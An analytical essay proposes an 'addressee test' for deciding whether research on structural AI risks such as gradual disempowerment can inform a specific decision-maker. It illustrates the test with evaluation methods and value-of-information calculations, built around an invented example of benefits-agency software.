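# The addressee test for research on structural AI risks

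## Structural AI risk and the problem of who should act

The addressee test is a question that researchers and their funders can ask before a study begins: for each result the study might produce, which decision-maker would change which choice? The addressee is the person or body with the authority to make that choice. Much applied research passes the test easily. The addressee of a vaccine trial, for example, is the drug regulator, who will approve or refuse the vaccine depending on the result. The test is harder to apply to research on structural AI risks, which are risks of harm from the incentives and interactions that AI creates among many actors rather than from a single accident or misuse, because there may be no particular person or body with authority over the choice that matters.

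*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes, for example, that researchers track the share of major corporate decisions that come mainly from AI systems. Whether a team found that the share was 5 per cent or 40, it is unclear who would act differently. A single company has little reason to change its practice because of an average across all companies, and the proposal does not tie the figure to any ministry's powers. Even a government eager to act could not tell whether 40 per cent was too much, because the paper lists as an open question the thresholds beyond which human influence is in serious trouble.

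How easy it is to identify who should act on a measurement depends a lot on scale. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, suggests a similar measurement of how often people override an AI's recommendations. Inside one hospital, the obvious people to use that number are the managers who bought the diagnostic software, since they can also restrict it. It is much harder to name who should use the number for a whole society.

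### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most analysts sorted the harms of AI into misuse and accidents, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Misuse means using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when someone fakes a video of a politician. Accidents happen when systems behave in ways nobody intended. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and so do the remedies they suggest, such as punishing the culprit or making the engineer more careful.

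Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to account for harms that occur even when the equipment works and everyone behaves sensibly. Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked properly and nobody misused them. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence. If better sensors and data analysis let one state track another's missile submarines, the exposed state has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives are purely defensive and no AI system takes part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible that scenario is.

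Existing pressures also shape how AI systems behave. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had blamed its brittle vision software. Engineers had switched the brake off under pressure that better software would not have removed. They feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

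So an accident can have structural causes, and the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary on the idea, warns that if the label means any risk in which structural causes are especially important, the category will have vague boundaries. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The vagueness matters less than it might seem, because one can ask whether a change in one party's conduct would remove a harm without first deciding which category the harm belongs in.

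Current overviews include a similar category under other names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates misuse and malfunctions from systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, in order to find points of intervention. It assigns responsibility for misuse to a human user. For misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, it assigns responsibility to the system, which has a developer. It attributes systemic risk to "emergent effects", which describes the problem but doesn't identify who should act.

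### Fault and authority

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, uses the combustion engine to illustrate the difficulty. He counts urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombers and climate change among the risks it brought, and it is hard to fault any one individual or group for them. In such cases, he writes, it is "harder to see a single agent whose behavior we could change". If a carmaker in 1910 had received a perfect forecast of the suburbs and the warming to come and stopped making cars, his competitors would have sold a few more.

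Zwetsloot and Dafoe also assume that in many situations the level of risk stays much the same after one agent changes its behaviour. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. A study of such a risk may therefore be correct, reach the people who build and buy the technology, and convince them, yet still not reduce the danger.

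Even people with authority may have little choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their machine speed put it at an operational disadvantage. Work knew about the accident risks, and more evidence about them would probably not have changed a decision that depended on what other states did. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can bind all the competitors at once, but no body has comparable authority over states.

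Two papers take this point further. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity as a whole has "no defined locus of authority" and can lose control through an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a problem specific to culture. People judge cultural change by preferences that culture has itself formed, so they may never feel a loss that would lead them to organise a boycott or vote a government out. This is a strong claim, given how often people complain about cultural decline, but if it is even partly true, the public is a poor addressee for findings about its own cultural drift.

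Structural research can still have an addressee. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks as harms from dynamics among many agents in which "no single agent is at fault". The addressee test concerns authority to act, which a body can have without being at fault. The companies that made refrigerants did not intend to thin the ozone layer, and one of them stopping alone would have achieved little. Governments were the addressee for research on the ozone layer because they could restrict the chemicals for everyone, which they did after signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

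This is why it is worth looking for an addressee. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect the long causal chain behind a structural harm to offer more opportunities for policy than the last step alone. They also think that changing many people's behaviour together is often the most effective approach and sometimes the only one. Someone has to make the rule that changes that behaviour. Researchers who work out who that is can aim a study where its results could matter, rather than risk addressing it to someone who can't make the rule, such as the carmaker.

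Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that collective rules require a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and the political means to punish those who cross them. A treaty negotiator or an inspectorate may be able to use research on monitoring, but research that helps people arrive at a common definition comes earlier, perhaps before any such body exists to use it.

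*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* illustrates how easily work on structural risks ends up with no one responsible for it. It describes these risks as a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs a bespoke approach. Its own strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment, though it notes that much of the same technical work will also be relevant to structural risks. This division of labour is defensible for a technical research programme.

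### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make the most developed argument about a structural AI risk. They define gradual disempowerment as a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power. They argue that institutions serve people tolerably well at present partly because people steer them by voting and buying, and partly because institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. AI threatens to end that dependence, which would also weaken people's ability to steer. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and with them the spending that guides what firms produce. Firms that insist on human oversight lose ground to firms that do not. In culture, ideas have always needed people to hold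 and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, spread and consume culture would remove that limit. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A state that lives on the profits of AI and polices its streets with machines needs them less, and so can ignore its citizens more easily, much as governments that live on oil revenue can.

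Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution cannot be relied on to restrain another, because the pressures spread between them. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If the state redistributes the wealth that AI creates, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and progressive taxes on AI revenue, but they expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, since whoever evades them gains an advantage. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, although they believe intervention is still possible.

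Critics have challenged the premises. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the framework depends on an estimate of how well societal systems serve people now, and that if Kulveit and colleagues have misjudged this, everything built on the estimate, including the policy proposals, needs to be reconsidered. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this type assume, openly or tacitly, that technological progress will be uninterrupted. These objections concern whether the danger is real and how it works, so someone who resolves them in favour of Kulveit and colleagues may still not know what to do next.

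Attempts to say who should respond to structural AI risks tend to be very broad. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how capable AI could cause job losses that leave people unable to afford basic needs. It places much of the risk management "downstream", in steering AI's integration into society and meeting people's needs. Many ministries, employers and charities work downstream, and none of them is responsible for all of it. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks progress in robotics, calls gradual disempowerment a "civilization-scale problem" that requires a whole-of-society approach. He may well be right, but a whole society cannot read a report and change a decision in response.

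### Describing a risk, finding options, recommending one

Part of the problem is that people expect the same research to do different jobs. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review (Maas, 2023), separates three kinds of work. Problem-clarifying research studies what the technology may become able to do, who will build it, and how it could cause harm. Option-identifying research maps the actors who could shape the outcome, the levers each holds, and how others might influence those actors. Prescriptive research sets priorities and argues for particular policies.

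Research on AI and taxation, for example, can clarify a problem by arguing that a state funded by AI profits will neglect its citizens. It can identify options by surveying which bodies could tax those profits and under what legal powers. It can also make a recommendation by urging a legislature to pass a particular tax.

Addressees first appear in the survey of options. Maas defines a key actor as one whose key decisions have significant impact on the outcomes of advanced AI, directly or through other actors' decisions. A key decision is a choice to use one's levers in ways that directly affect those outcomes and are hard to reverse. The addressee test requires a similar choice, but it need not be hard to reverse, so a ministry that could revise its rule next year still counts.

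According to Maas, most of the field's substantive work has gone into clarifying the problem. The division into accidents, misuse and structure is part of that work, as is most of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's two lead authors, says in a follow-up, *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* (2025), that the paper was mostly about how things might go wrong, while much of the interest it attracted was in solutions.

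*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) adopts the argument about states that no longer need their citizens. It concludes that governments should enact a token tax, a kind of robot tax, before they lose the incentive to do so, which gives the paper an addressee, a choice and a rough deadline. But a clear addressee doesn't guarantee sound evidence. To show what happens to states that live on rents, the paper asserts that most citizens of oil producers including Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false.

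The tax proposal also borrowed its mechanism from *Gradual Disempowerment*, which had no comparable addressee, and it is unclear whether that paper would pass the test. Dafoe guesses that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lies in things other than the written answer, such as the expertise and credibility that researchers build while working on it. This is only one person's estimate, and he directed a research centre in the field. But even if the true figure is half that, judging research only by its results would rule out worthwhile work. Without any test, a team could spend years measuring the share of corporate decisions that come from AI and produce a number that no one is in a position to use. This leaves the question of when the lack of an addressee should stop a study.

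## The test stated exactly

To say when a missing addressee should stop a study, one first has to say what counts as having an addressee. It can't be enough that somebody in government might find the results useful, because that is true of almost any study. A study passes the addressee test if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. There is a named addressee with the authority to make a particular choice.
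2. The choice is live, so the addressee has at least two options that he or she could really take.
3. The researchers have written down the results the study might produce.
4. The addressee would choose differently after at least two of those results.
5. The researchers will deliver the result before the choice closes.

An addressee needs the authority to act as well as the willingness. Suppose a caseworker in a welfare office would switch off a fraud-detection program if a study showed that it was often wrong. She is still not an addressee if only head office can switch it off.

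Addressing the study to "policymakers" is also not enough. Michael Quinn Patton, an American specialist in evaluating public programmes, and Douglas Horton made this point in a 2009 brief for ILAC, an initiative on learning in agricultural research. They call audiences "amorphous, anonymous entities" and think that even naming an agency is too vague, because findings are used by people rather than organisations. The addressee test is slightly more lenient. A board that decides by majority vote can be an addressee, although the researchers still need to know who sits on it and notice when its members change. Patton (2012), in *Situation Analysis Conducted Jointly With Primary Intended Users*, describes an evaluation due to start just a month after a new director took over from one who had retired after 15 years of service. Someone would have to ask the new director how the findings would be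 used, because the old director's plans might no longer apply.

An addressee can have full authority but no real choice. For example, a hospital director may be in charge of buying diagnostic software that her department can't run without, but only one product is licensed. A study that compares this product with an unlicensed rival can't change what she buys.

The list of results has to exist before the study because almost any finding can justify a decision afterwards. An education minister who can ban or allow AI tutors might commission a study of how schools use them. If it shows that some pupils learn faster and others copy their homework, the minister can cite it for whichever decision he already preferred.

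Even with a list, every result may lead to the same choice. A police chief might plan to buy a face-recognition system whether it turns out to be 80 or 99 per cent accurate, because the neighbouring force has one. If *c(r)* is the choice the addressee would make after result *r*, the test requires two results for which *c(r₁)* ≠ *c(r₂)*. Two are enough because at least one of those choices must differ from the one the addressee would make without the study. Both results have to be realistic, or any study could pass because of an absurd result, such as a system that never recognises anyone.

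Finally, an exam board that chooses its marking software in June can't use a study of that software that appears in October. The requirement of a live choice already covers this deadline, since a choice is live only while it is open. The deadline deserves a separate line because researchers can often do something about it, by starting earlier or measuring less, whereas they can rarely give an addressee more options. Patton (2008), in *Intended Uses of Findings*, writes that an evaluation needs advance planning if it is to inform a specific decision in time. He compares people who give no real thought to what they want from an evaluation until the end to a couple he met at the Grand Canyon. They wanted to hike down into it for a couple of days, but could do little more than a short day hike because hikers had to apply for overnight permits four months in advance.

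### Andreasen's backward method

"Addressee test" is a label for something that people in market research and evaluation already do, though the name does not seem to be established in either field. The marketing professor Alan Andreasen described one version in "Backward Market Research", a 1985 *Harvard Business Review* article.

Andreasen reversed the usual order of research, which begins with a problem. The Decision Lab's *Why Is the Backward Research Method So Effective?*, an article from a behavioural-science consultancy, gives the example of a bank manager whose branch is attracting far fewer new customers than forecast. She hires a researcher, who lists possible causes and then interviews customers and employees. He reports that some customers are delighted, a few are unhappy and most are indifferent. She mostly knew this already, and it doesn't help her decide what to do.

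In the backward method, the manager and the researcher start with the decision. They work out how the manager will use the findings, which means finding out what she is prepared to do about the problem. In the example, she would offer customers gifts for recommending the bank. She would offer a better interest rate on new accounts only if competitors were doing so. She would not advertise in local media or change her employees' pay or hours.

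Next, they draft the final report, with empty tables and chart outlines, before collecting any data. The manager then has to consider what each figure she has asked for would change. She can also set a threshold, such as the percentage of customers who would have to be interested in a referral scheme for her to launch one. The researcher waits until then to decide what data would fill the tables. In this case he can concentrate on how customers respond to gifts and interest rates, and drop the interviews with employees. The rest of the study proceeds as usual. The early conversations may take ten hours or more, compared with an hour at most for a normal first meeting.

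The Decision Lab does not discuss a danger in this example. The manager rules out changing pay before anyone has looked at the staff. If underpaid employees are driving customers away, no one runs the study that could have shown her this. The researcher should instead ask whether she would change pay if a study found that poor service by unhappy staff explained most of the shortfall. If the answer is still no, she loses little by dropping that study. The addressee test uses this conditional form because people's willingness to act can depend on what the study finds.

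Meleney and Holzwarth, in *Beginning at the End*, come closest to the full test. They adapted Andreasen's method for start-ups at Duke University's Center for Advanced Hindsight. Founders often say they want to understand their customers better, and Meleney and Holzwarth ask what business decision this would affect. They want founders to settle, before the study, which decision would follow from each possible outcome and how the company would carry it out.

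Meleney and Holzwarth give the example of a company whose app helps people save for retirement. The company plans to compare the existing app with two new versions, one that sends reminders and one that makes users accountable to other people. They ask whether the company would adopt the accountability version if it doubled people's savings. The company also needs to know what it would do if neither version helped, which is a harder case because it might be tempted to launch its favourite anyway.

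### Patton's simulation of use

Patton includes a similar check in utilization-focused evaluation, a longer procedure based on the premise that one should judge an evaluation by whether people use it. The check, a simulation of use, is the eighth of twelve steps in his *Utilization-Focused Evaluation (U-FE) Checklist* (2002) and comes just before data collection. By then the evaluator has recruited the "primary intended users", who have a direct stake in the evaluation and responsibility for applying its findings. The evaluator has also identified upcoming decisions and deadlines, and agreed with the users on what they want to know and how to find it out.

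In the simulation, the evaluator first invents findings that are realistic, given the planned design and measures, and varied enough that the users face more than one possible result. The users then interpret these findings as though they were real. If they struggle to use them, the evaluator changes the design or collects additional data. Finally, the users explicitly decide whether the evaluation is worth doing, given its likely costs and expected uses. This forethought is easy to skip. In a follow-up of 20 federal health evaluations, Patton found that none of the people interviewed had carefully considered how they would use the findings before receiving them.

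Andreasen leaves the tables empty, and Patton fills them with invented numbers. The numbers probably help, because a manager can easily promise to act on "the satisfaction score" but will find it harder to say what she would do about a score of 62.

Ramírez and Brodhead (2013), in *Utilization Focused Evaluation*, report how five research projects on information technology in Asia used Patton's steps. They distinguish the simulation, which tries out the data that the instruments should produce, from a pilot, which tries out the instruments themselves, such as a questionnaire. At LIRNEasia, a think tank that studies communications policy, the evaluator drew up the tables and figures for the final report, filled them with hypothetical results, and discussed the implications with the main intended user. They realised that they would need more information to draw useful conclusions, including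 a map of the network of scholars they were evaluating.

Other projects changed their questions too. The team at SIRCA, a programme to strengthen research skills, went through simulated answers to every question in its survey and discarded those that were irrelevant, biased or redundant. DREAM-IT, a research programme in Mongolia, imagined a best case and a worst case, then added questions about policy influence and sustainability. PANACeA, a network for research on digital health, skipped the simulation to save time and began collecting data, but had to go back and do it.

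These reports are good evidence that a simulation can improve a study. They provide much less evidence about whether it can stop one, because all five projects went on to produce an evaluation report. The teams had also volunteered to try the procedure, with mentors to help them, so they had little reason to conclude that their evaluations weren't worth doing.

Patton's final decision also differs from the addressee test by including the cost of the study, which the five conditions leave out. In addition, Patton accepts uses that don't involve a choice, such as producing lessons for other programmes or teaching staff to think like evaluators. For example, when funding became uncertain for ISIF, a small-grants programme among the five projects in Asia, it redirected its evaluation towards the work of its own secretariat, partly to gather material for a fundraising campaign. The evaluation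 had a clear use and clear users, but to pass the addressee test, ISIF would also have needed a donor who would give money after some findings and withhold it after others.

### An invented example: the benefits agency

Suppose an agency that pays housing benefit uses software to read each claim and recommend paying or refusing it. When the software recommends a refusal, officials have five working days to overrule it. If nobody does, the agency sends the refusal letter. The head of the agency can change this rule so that no refusal takes effect until an official approves it. The change would require more staff, and she has to decide by 1 December, when she submits next year's budget.

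Researchers propose to measure how often officials overrule the recommended refusals, and they can report by 1 November. Before they collect data, they show the head three invented results and ask what she would do after each.

| Share of recommended refusals that officials overrule | The head's choice | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | Keep the present rule | The software is rarely wrong |
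| 10 per cent | Require sign-off | Officials probably miss other wrong refusals |
| 25 per cent | Require sign-off | The software is too unreliable to act on without a person's approval |

The study passes the test. The head has the authority to make the rule, both options are open to her, and the results will arrive a month before her deadline. She would make the same choice at 10 per cent as at 25, but the study still passes because she would choose differently at 2 per cent. The researchers can also ask her where she would switch. If she says 5 per cent, they need enough data to tell whether the true figure is above or below 5, but not enough to distinguish 10 from 25. Whether the study is worth its cost also depends on how likely each result is and how much harm a wrong choice would do.

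Suppose the head looks at the first row again and wonders why officials overruled so few refusals. The officials may have read the files and agreed with the software, or they may not have opened them. She can't tell which from the study, so she says she would also require sign-off at 2 per cent, to be safe. Her choice is now the same in every row.

The researchers ask whether any finding would persuade her to keep the present rule. She says it would help to know whether the refusals were correct, so they redesign the study. Experienced officials will decide a sample of the same claims without seeing what the software recommended. If they refuse nearly all the claims the software would refuse, she will keep the present rule, and if they would pay many of them, she will require sign-off. The redesigned study passes the test if the researchers can still finish it on time. They may no longer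 need to count how often officials overrule the software.

In a third version, the minister has promised parliament that a person will approve every refusal, and the head intends to keep that promise. Her choice is again the same in every row, but this time she can't think of any finding that would change it. The study fails the test, and better measurements would not change that. The researchers might look for someone else with a choice to make, such as the software company if it is deciding whether to retrain its system. They would then need to draw up a new table with the company, since different results may matter to it.

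### Importance, relevance and audience

In all three versions of the example, wrongly refusing housing benefit can leave a family unable to pay the rent, so the importance of the subject doesn't determine which study passes. An unimportant study can also pass. If the head would choose whichever of two sign-off forms officials complete faster, timing a few officials with each form meets all five conditions.

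Policy relevance is also a weaker requirement. A study is relevant to policy if it concerns something governments make decisions about, as a study of automated refusals does. It can be relevant even after the decision has been made, or when no finding would affect it. The proposal by Kulveit and colleagues to track the share of corporate decisions that come from AI is relevant to several areas of policy but still lacks an addressee.

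It is even easier to mistake an audience for an addressee. Journalists, housing charities and the heads of other agencies might all read a report on the benefits software with interest. The ILAC brief suggests three questions for finding the people with a stake in an evaluation: who knows about the programme, who cares about it, and who can use the evaluation to change it. Claimants may know and care more than anyone, but the head of the agency is the addressee because she can change the rule.

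### What the addressee would do and what she should do

The fourth condition is a prediction about how the addressee will behave. It does not require her to choose well. In the version of the example that passes, the head treats an overruling rate of 2 per cent as a sign that the software is reliable. This is a poor inference, because her officials may have stopped reading the files. Researchers who notice this should tell her and improve the study, but the original design would still have passed.

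A study can pass the test because the addressee would misuse it. If the head would respond to a high overruling rate by disciplining the officials who disagree with the software, the result would change her choice and the study would pass, though claimants would probably be worse off. Patton asks evaluators to identify possible misuses and plan for them, which is separate from finding out whether anyone would act.

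Researchers can make the opposite mistake by filling in the table themselves with what a sensible agency head should do after each result. Nearly every study will then pass, because sensible people respond to evidence. The researchers may be right that the head ought to ignore the minister's promise if sign-off turns out to be useless, but their study won't change the rule if she would honor the promise anyway.

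Asking the addressee is better than guessing, though her answer isn't proof. An agency head has a reason to tell visiting researchers that she will follow the evidence, so they can check whether her draft budget includes money for the extra officials.

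## What a result is worth to a decision

A study can pass the addressee test and still cost more than it is worth. Suppose the head of the benefits agency would change her rule only after one fairly unlikely result, and the change would save very little. The study meets all five conditions, but she should not pay much for it. Decision theorists measure the study's benefit as the value of information, which is the expected improvement in her decision from learning the result before she chooses. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed much of the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961).

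A simpler version of the agency's problem shows the calculation. The head thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the software is causing serious harm by refusing many families who are entitled to help with the rent. Requiring an official to sign off every refusal would prevent the harm, but at a loss of 20. Keeping the present rule means no loss if the software is sound and a loss of 100 if it is causing harm. These figures require her to put salaries and evictions on a single scale. Others may dispute her comparison, but she makes one implicitly whichever rule she chooses.

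If she decides now, the present rule has an expected value of 0.3 × −100 = −30, and sign-off has a value of −20. She should require sign-off, even though there is a 70 per cent chance it will be unnecessary.

### The price of certainty

In a 1966 paper, Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, asked what a company should pay a clairvoyant to remove its uncertainty. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

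A clairvoyant could tell the agency head whether the software is causing harm. If it is (probability 0.3), she would require sign-off at a cost of 20. If it isn't (probability 0.7), she would keep the present rule at no cost. Her expected value would be 0.3 × −20 = −6, which is 14 better than the −20 she gets by deciding now. She should therefore pay the clairvoyant up to 14.

This amount is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. Let *s* be a possible state of the world, such as the software causing harm, and let *p(s)* be its probability. If *u(a, s)* is the value of choosing option *a* in that state, then:

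EVPI = Σₛ p(s) maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

In the first term, the head learns the state and then picks the best option for it. In the second, she has to pick one option before she knows the state.

Howard pointed out that no real study of the same question could be worth more than the clairvoyant's fee. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020), guidance for the health economics society ISPOR, recommends stopping the analysis if the research would cost more than that. The agency shouldn't spend 15 on a study of its software, however good the study is. A study that costs 10 might be worthwhile, depending on how reliable it is.

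The ceiling also depends on what the head believes at the start. If she put the chance of harm at 0.9, she would be fairly sure she needed sign-off, and perfect information would be worth only 2. Perfect information is worth the most when the chance of harm is 0.2, because the two rules are then equally good. Its value there is 16. Where there is little evidence for a starting probability, Fenwick and colleagues suggest asking experts for one. Leaving an uncertain quantity out of the analysis amounts to assuming it is already known.

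People's uncertainty about a quantity is a poor guide to the value of studying it. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what its lowest competitor will bid. The range of possible competing bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the competing bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the cost. A company that knows the competing bid can go just below it and win, while knowing its own cost only keeps it out of contracts that would lose money.

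### Studies that can be wrong

Real studies can be wrong. Suppose the agency can commission the redesigned study, in which experienced officials decide a sample of claims again. Suppose also that its result, either reassuring or alarming, is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the software is causing harm.

The chance of a reassuring result is 0.62, made up of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from cases where the software is sound and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 from cases where the study has missed the harm. After a reassuring result, the chance of harm is therefore 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or just under 0.1. The present rule then has an expected value of about −9.7, and the head should keep it. After an alarming result, the chance of harm is about 0.63, and she should require sign-off.

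Before she sees the result, her expected value is 0.62 × −9.7 plus 0.38 × −20, which comes to −13.6. The study is therefore worth 6.4. This is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI. If *r* is a possible result and *p(s | r)* is the probability of a state once she has seen that result, then:

EVSI = Σᵣ p(r) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | r) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

Subtracting the cost of the study gives its net benefit. At a cost of 5 the study is worth doing, with 1.4 to spare.

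A study that is right only 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing to her, because she would choose sign-off whatever it found. A reassuring result would lower her estimate of the chance of harm from 0.3 to 0.22, but the present rule would then have an expected value of −22, which is still worse than −20 for sign-off. An alarming result would strengthen the case for sign-off.

| How often the study is right | Chance of a reassuring result | Chance of harm after that result | Best choice after that result | Value of the study |
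|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.54 | 0.22 | Sign-off | 0 |
| 80 per cent | 0.62 | 0.10 | Present rule | 6.4 |
| 100 per cent | 0.70 | 0 | Present rule | 14 |

The head should switch to the present rule only if the chance of harm falls below 0.2, so the study has to be right more than about 63 per cent of the time to have any value. Above that level, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.38 to the study's value. Researchers can use figures like these to decide whether a larger sample is worth paying for.

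Weak studies can be useful together. Suppose the agency commissions two studies that are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. If both are reassuring, the chance of harm falls to 0.16, and the head should keep the present rule. The chance of two reassuring results is 0.3, and the head then gains 4, so the pair is worth 1.2. Anyone who judged the studies one at a time would reject both. This is a weakness of applying the addressee test to single studies, especially in a field where most evidence is weak and has to accumulate.

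### Why a result that changes nothing is worth nothing

The 60 per cent study has no value because sign-off is best after either result. The same is true of any study in which one option, *b*, is best after every possible result. The first term of the EVSI formula is then Σᵣ p(r) Σₛ p(s | r) u(b, s). The probabilities the head would hold after each result, weighted by how likely that result is, average out to the probabilities she holds now, so the term equals Σₛ p(s) u(b, s). This is what she would expect to get by choosing *b* without a study, and subtracting the second term leaves zero.

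In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a more general theorem, that a free result never lowers the expected value of a decision. This is because someone who learns a result can still choose as she would have without it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the value is zero only if every result leads to the same choice or the decision-maker is already certain what the result will be. The fourth condition of the addressee test rules out both cases, since it requires two realistic results that lead to different choices.

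The theorem depends on several assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its conclusion "clearly false" without them. One assumption is that learning the result doesn't alter the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for later. He lights it to check that it is dry, which uses it up.

Another assumption is that the decision-maker will respond sensibly to what she learns. The head of the agency might take the 60 per cent study at face value and keep the present rule after a reassuring result. Her expected value would then be −21.2, worse than if she had never commissioned the study, yet the study would still pass the addressee test. If the minister's promise means that she will require sign-off whatever happens, she gains nothing from the 80 per cent study, although it would be worth 6.4 to someone free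 to act on it.

### Pricing research on a heart drug

Health economists have applied these formulas to real treatments. In *Priority setting for research in health care*, Philips, Claxton and colleagues (2006) studied a class of drugs that stop blood platelets from clumping in patients with certain acute heart conditions. Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, had already appraised the drugs twice. Doctors could give them early as part of general treatment, only around procedures such as angioplasty, or not at all.

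On the evidence available, early use was the best choice. Compared with no use, it cost about £5,700 for each additional quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life weighted by the patient's health. That was good value by the £30,000 threshold that Philips and colleagues mainly used. To find out what certainty would be worth, they ran their model many times with different plausible values for unknowns such as how well the drugs worked. In each run they compared their chosen strategy with the one that turned out to be best. The average loss was £43 per episode of illness.

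About 60,000 patients a year would benefit from better information. Over ten years, with future benefits discounted, the EVPI came to £20.032 million. It ranged from £11.46 million to £35.56 million under other assumptions about the threshold and how long the drugs would stay in use. A £40 million trial would therefore have been a poor use of money, but a £5 million trial might have been worthwhile. As in the agency example, the EVPI was highest where the choice was closest, which here was when the threshold was about equal to the cost per QALY.

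Philips and colleagues argue against setting research priorities by the burden of disease. A common and serious disease may not involve any treatment decision that a study would improve, while a rarer one may involve several. For the same reason, research on an important AI risk may not pass the addressee test.

Their paper demonstrates a method rather than recording a funder's decision. Funders in Britain and the United States have supported pilot projects, but Fenwick and colleagues reported in 2020 that use of the method in real decisions remained limited. They attribute this partly to a perception that the analysis is complex, hard to interpret and slow to compute, and partly to a shortage of people who can do it.

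### Results that people ignore

The £20 million figure also depends on the assumption that doctors will adopt whatever treatment the research favours. *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information* (Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher, 2008) drops this assumption and distinguishes what people would gain by knowing more from the value of implementation, which is what they would gain by acting on what they already know.

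One of their case studies is orlistat, a drug for obesity. NICE had recommended it for some patients, and about half of those eligible were receiving it. In a simplified model, removing all uncertainty about the drug was worth £24 per patient, or about £2 million in total, if everyone then received the right treatment. Getting every eligible patient treated on the existing evidence was worth £81 per patient, or £6.8 million. Persuading doctors to prescribe the drug was potentially worth more than three times as much as the best possible research on it.

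Suppose the benefits agency commissions the 80 per cent study but follows the result only a quarter of the time, and keeps sign-off the rest of the time. The value of the study falls from 6.4 to 1.6. Getting the agency to follow the result every time would therefore be worth 4.8. If the study costs 3, it is a waste of money at present, but it would be worthwhile if the agency followed the result half the time.

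*Expected health benefits of additional evidence* (Claxton, Griffin and colleagues, 2013), a paper for an American research funder, argues that another study is usually the wrong way to persuade an agency like this. If the evidence is already good enough, better dissemination or stronger incentives may do more. The paper adds that if people are very unlikely to implement a finding and nothing else would persuade them, a funder might prefer research whose potential benefits are smaller but more likely to be realised.

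They also consider doctors who will change their practice only if a trial shows a large improvement. Large improvements are less likely than small ones, so this caution lowers the trial's value. Researchers can account for the same effect by asking an addressee how sure she would need to be before switching. If the head of the agency insisted on near-certainty before giving up sign-off, even the 80 per cent study would be worth nothing, because a reassuring result would still leave about a 10 per cent chance of harm.

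### Options missing from the list

All the agency's figures so far compare two rules. Suppose an official proposes a third, under which staff sign off only those refusals that would put a claimant at risk of eviction. This costs 8 and leaves a tenth of the harm. Its expected value is −8 − (0.3 × 10) = −11, which is 9 better than full sign-off. The proposal is worth more to the agency than the 80 per cent study, and the agency could not have found it by calculating over the two old rules, because maxₐ covers only the options already listed.

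The proposal also reduces the value of the study from 6.4 to 0, because the new rule is the best choice whichever result the study gives. After an alarming result, the new rule has an expected value of about −14.3, compared with −20 for full sign-off. After a reassuring result, it has an expected value of about −9.0, compared with −9.7 for the present rule. The value of perfect information falls from 14 to 5.6.

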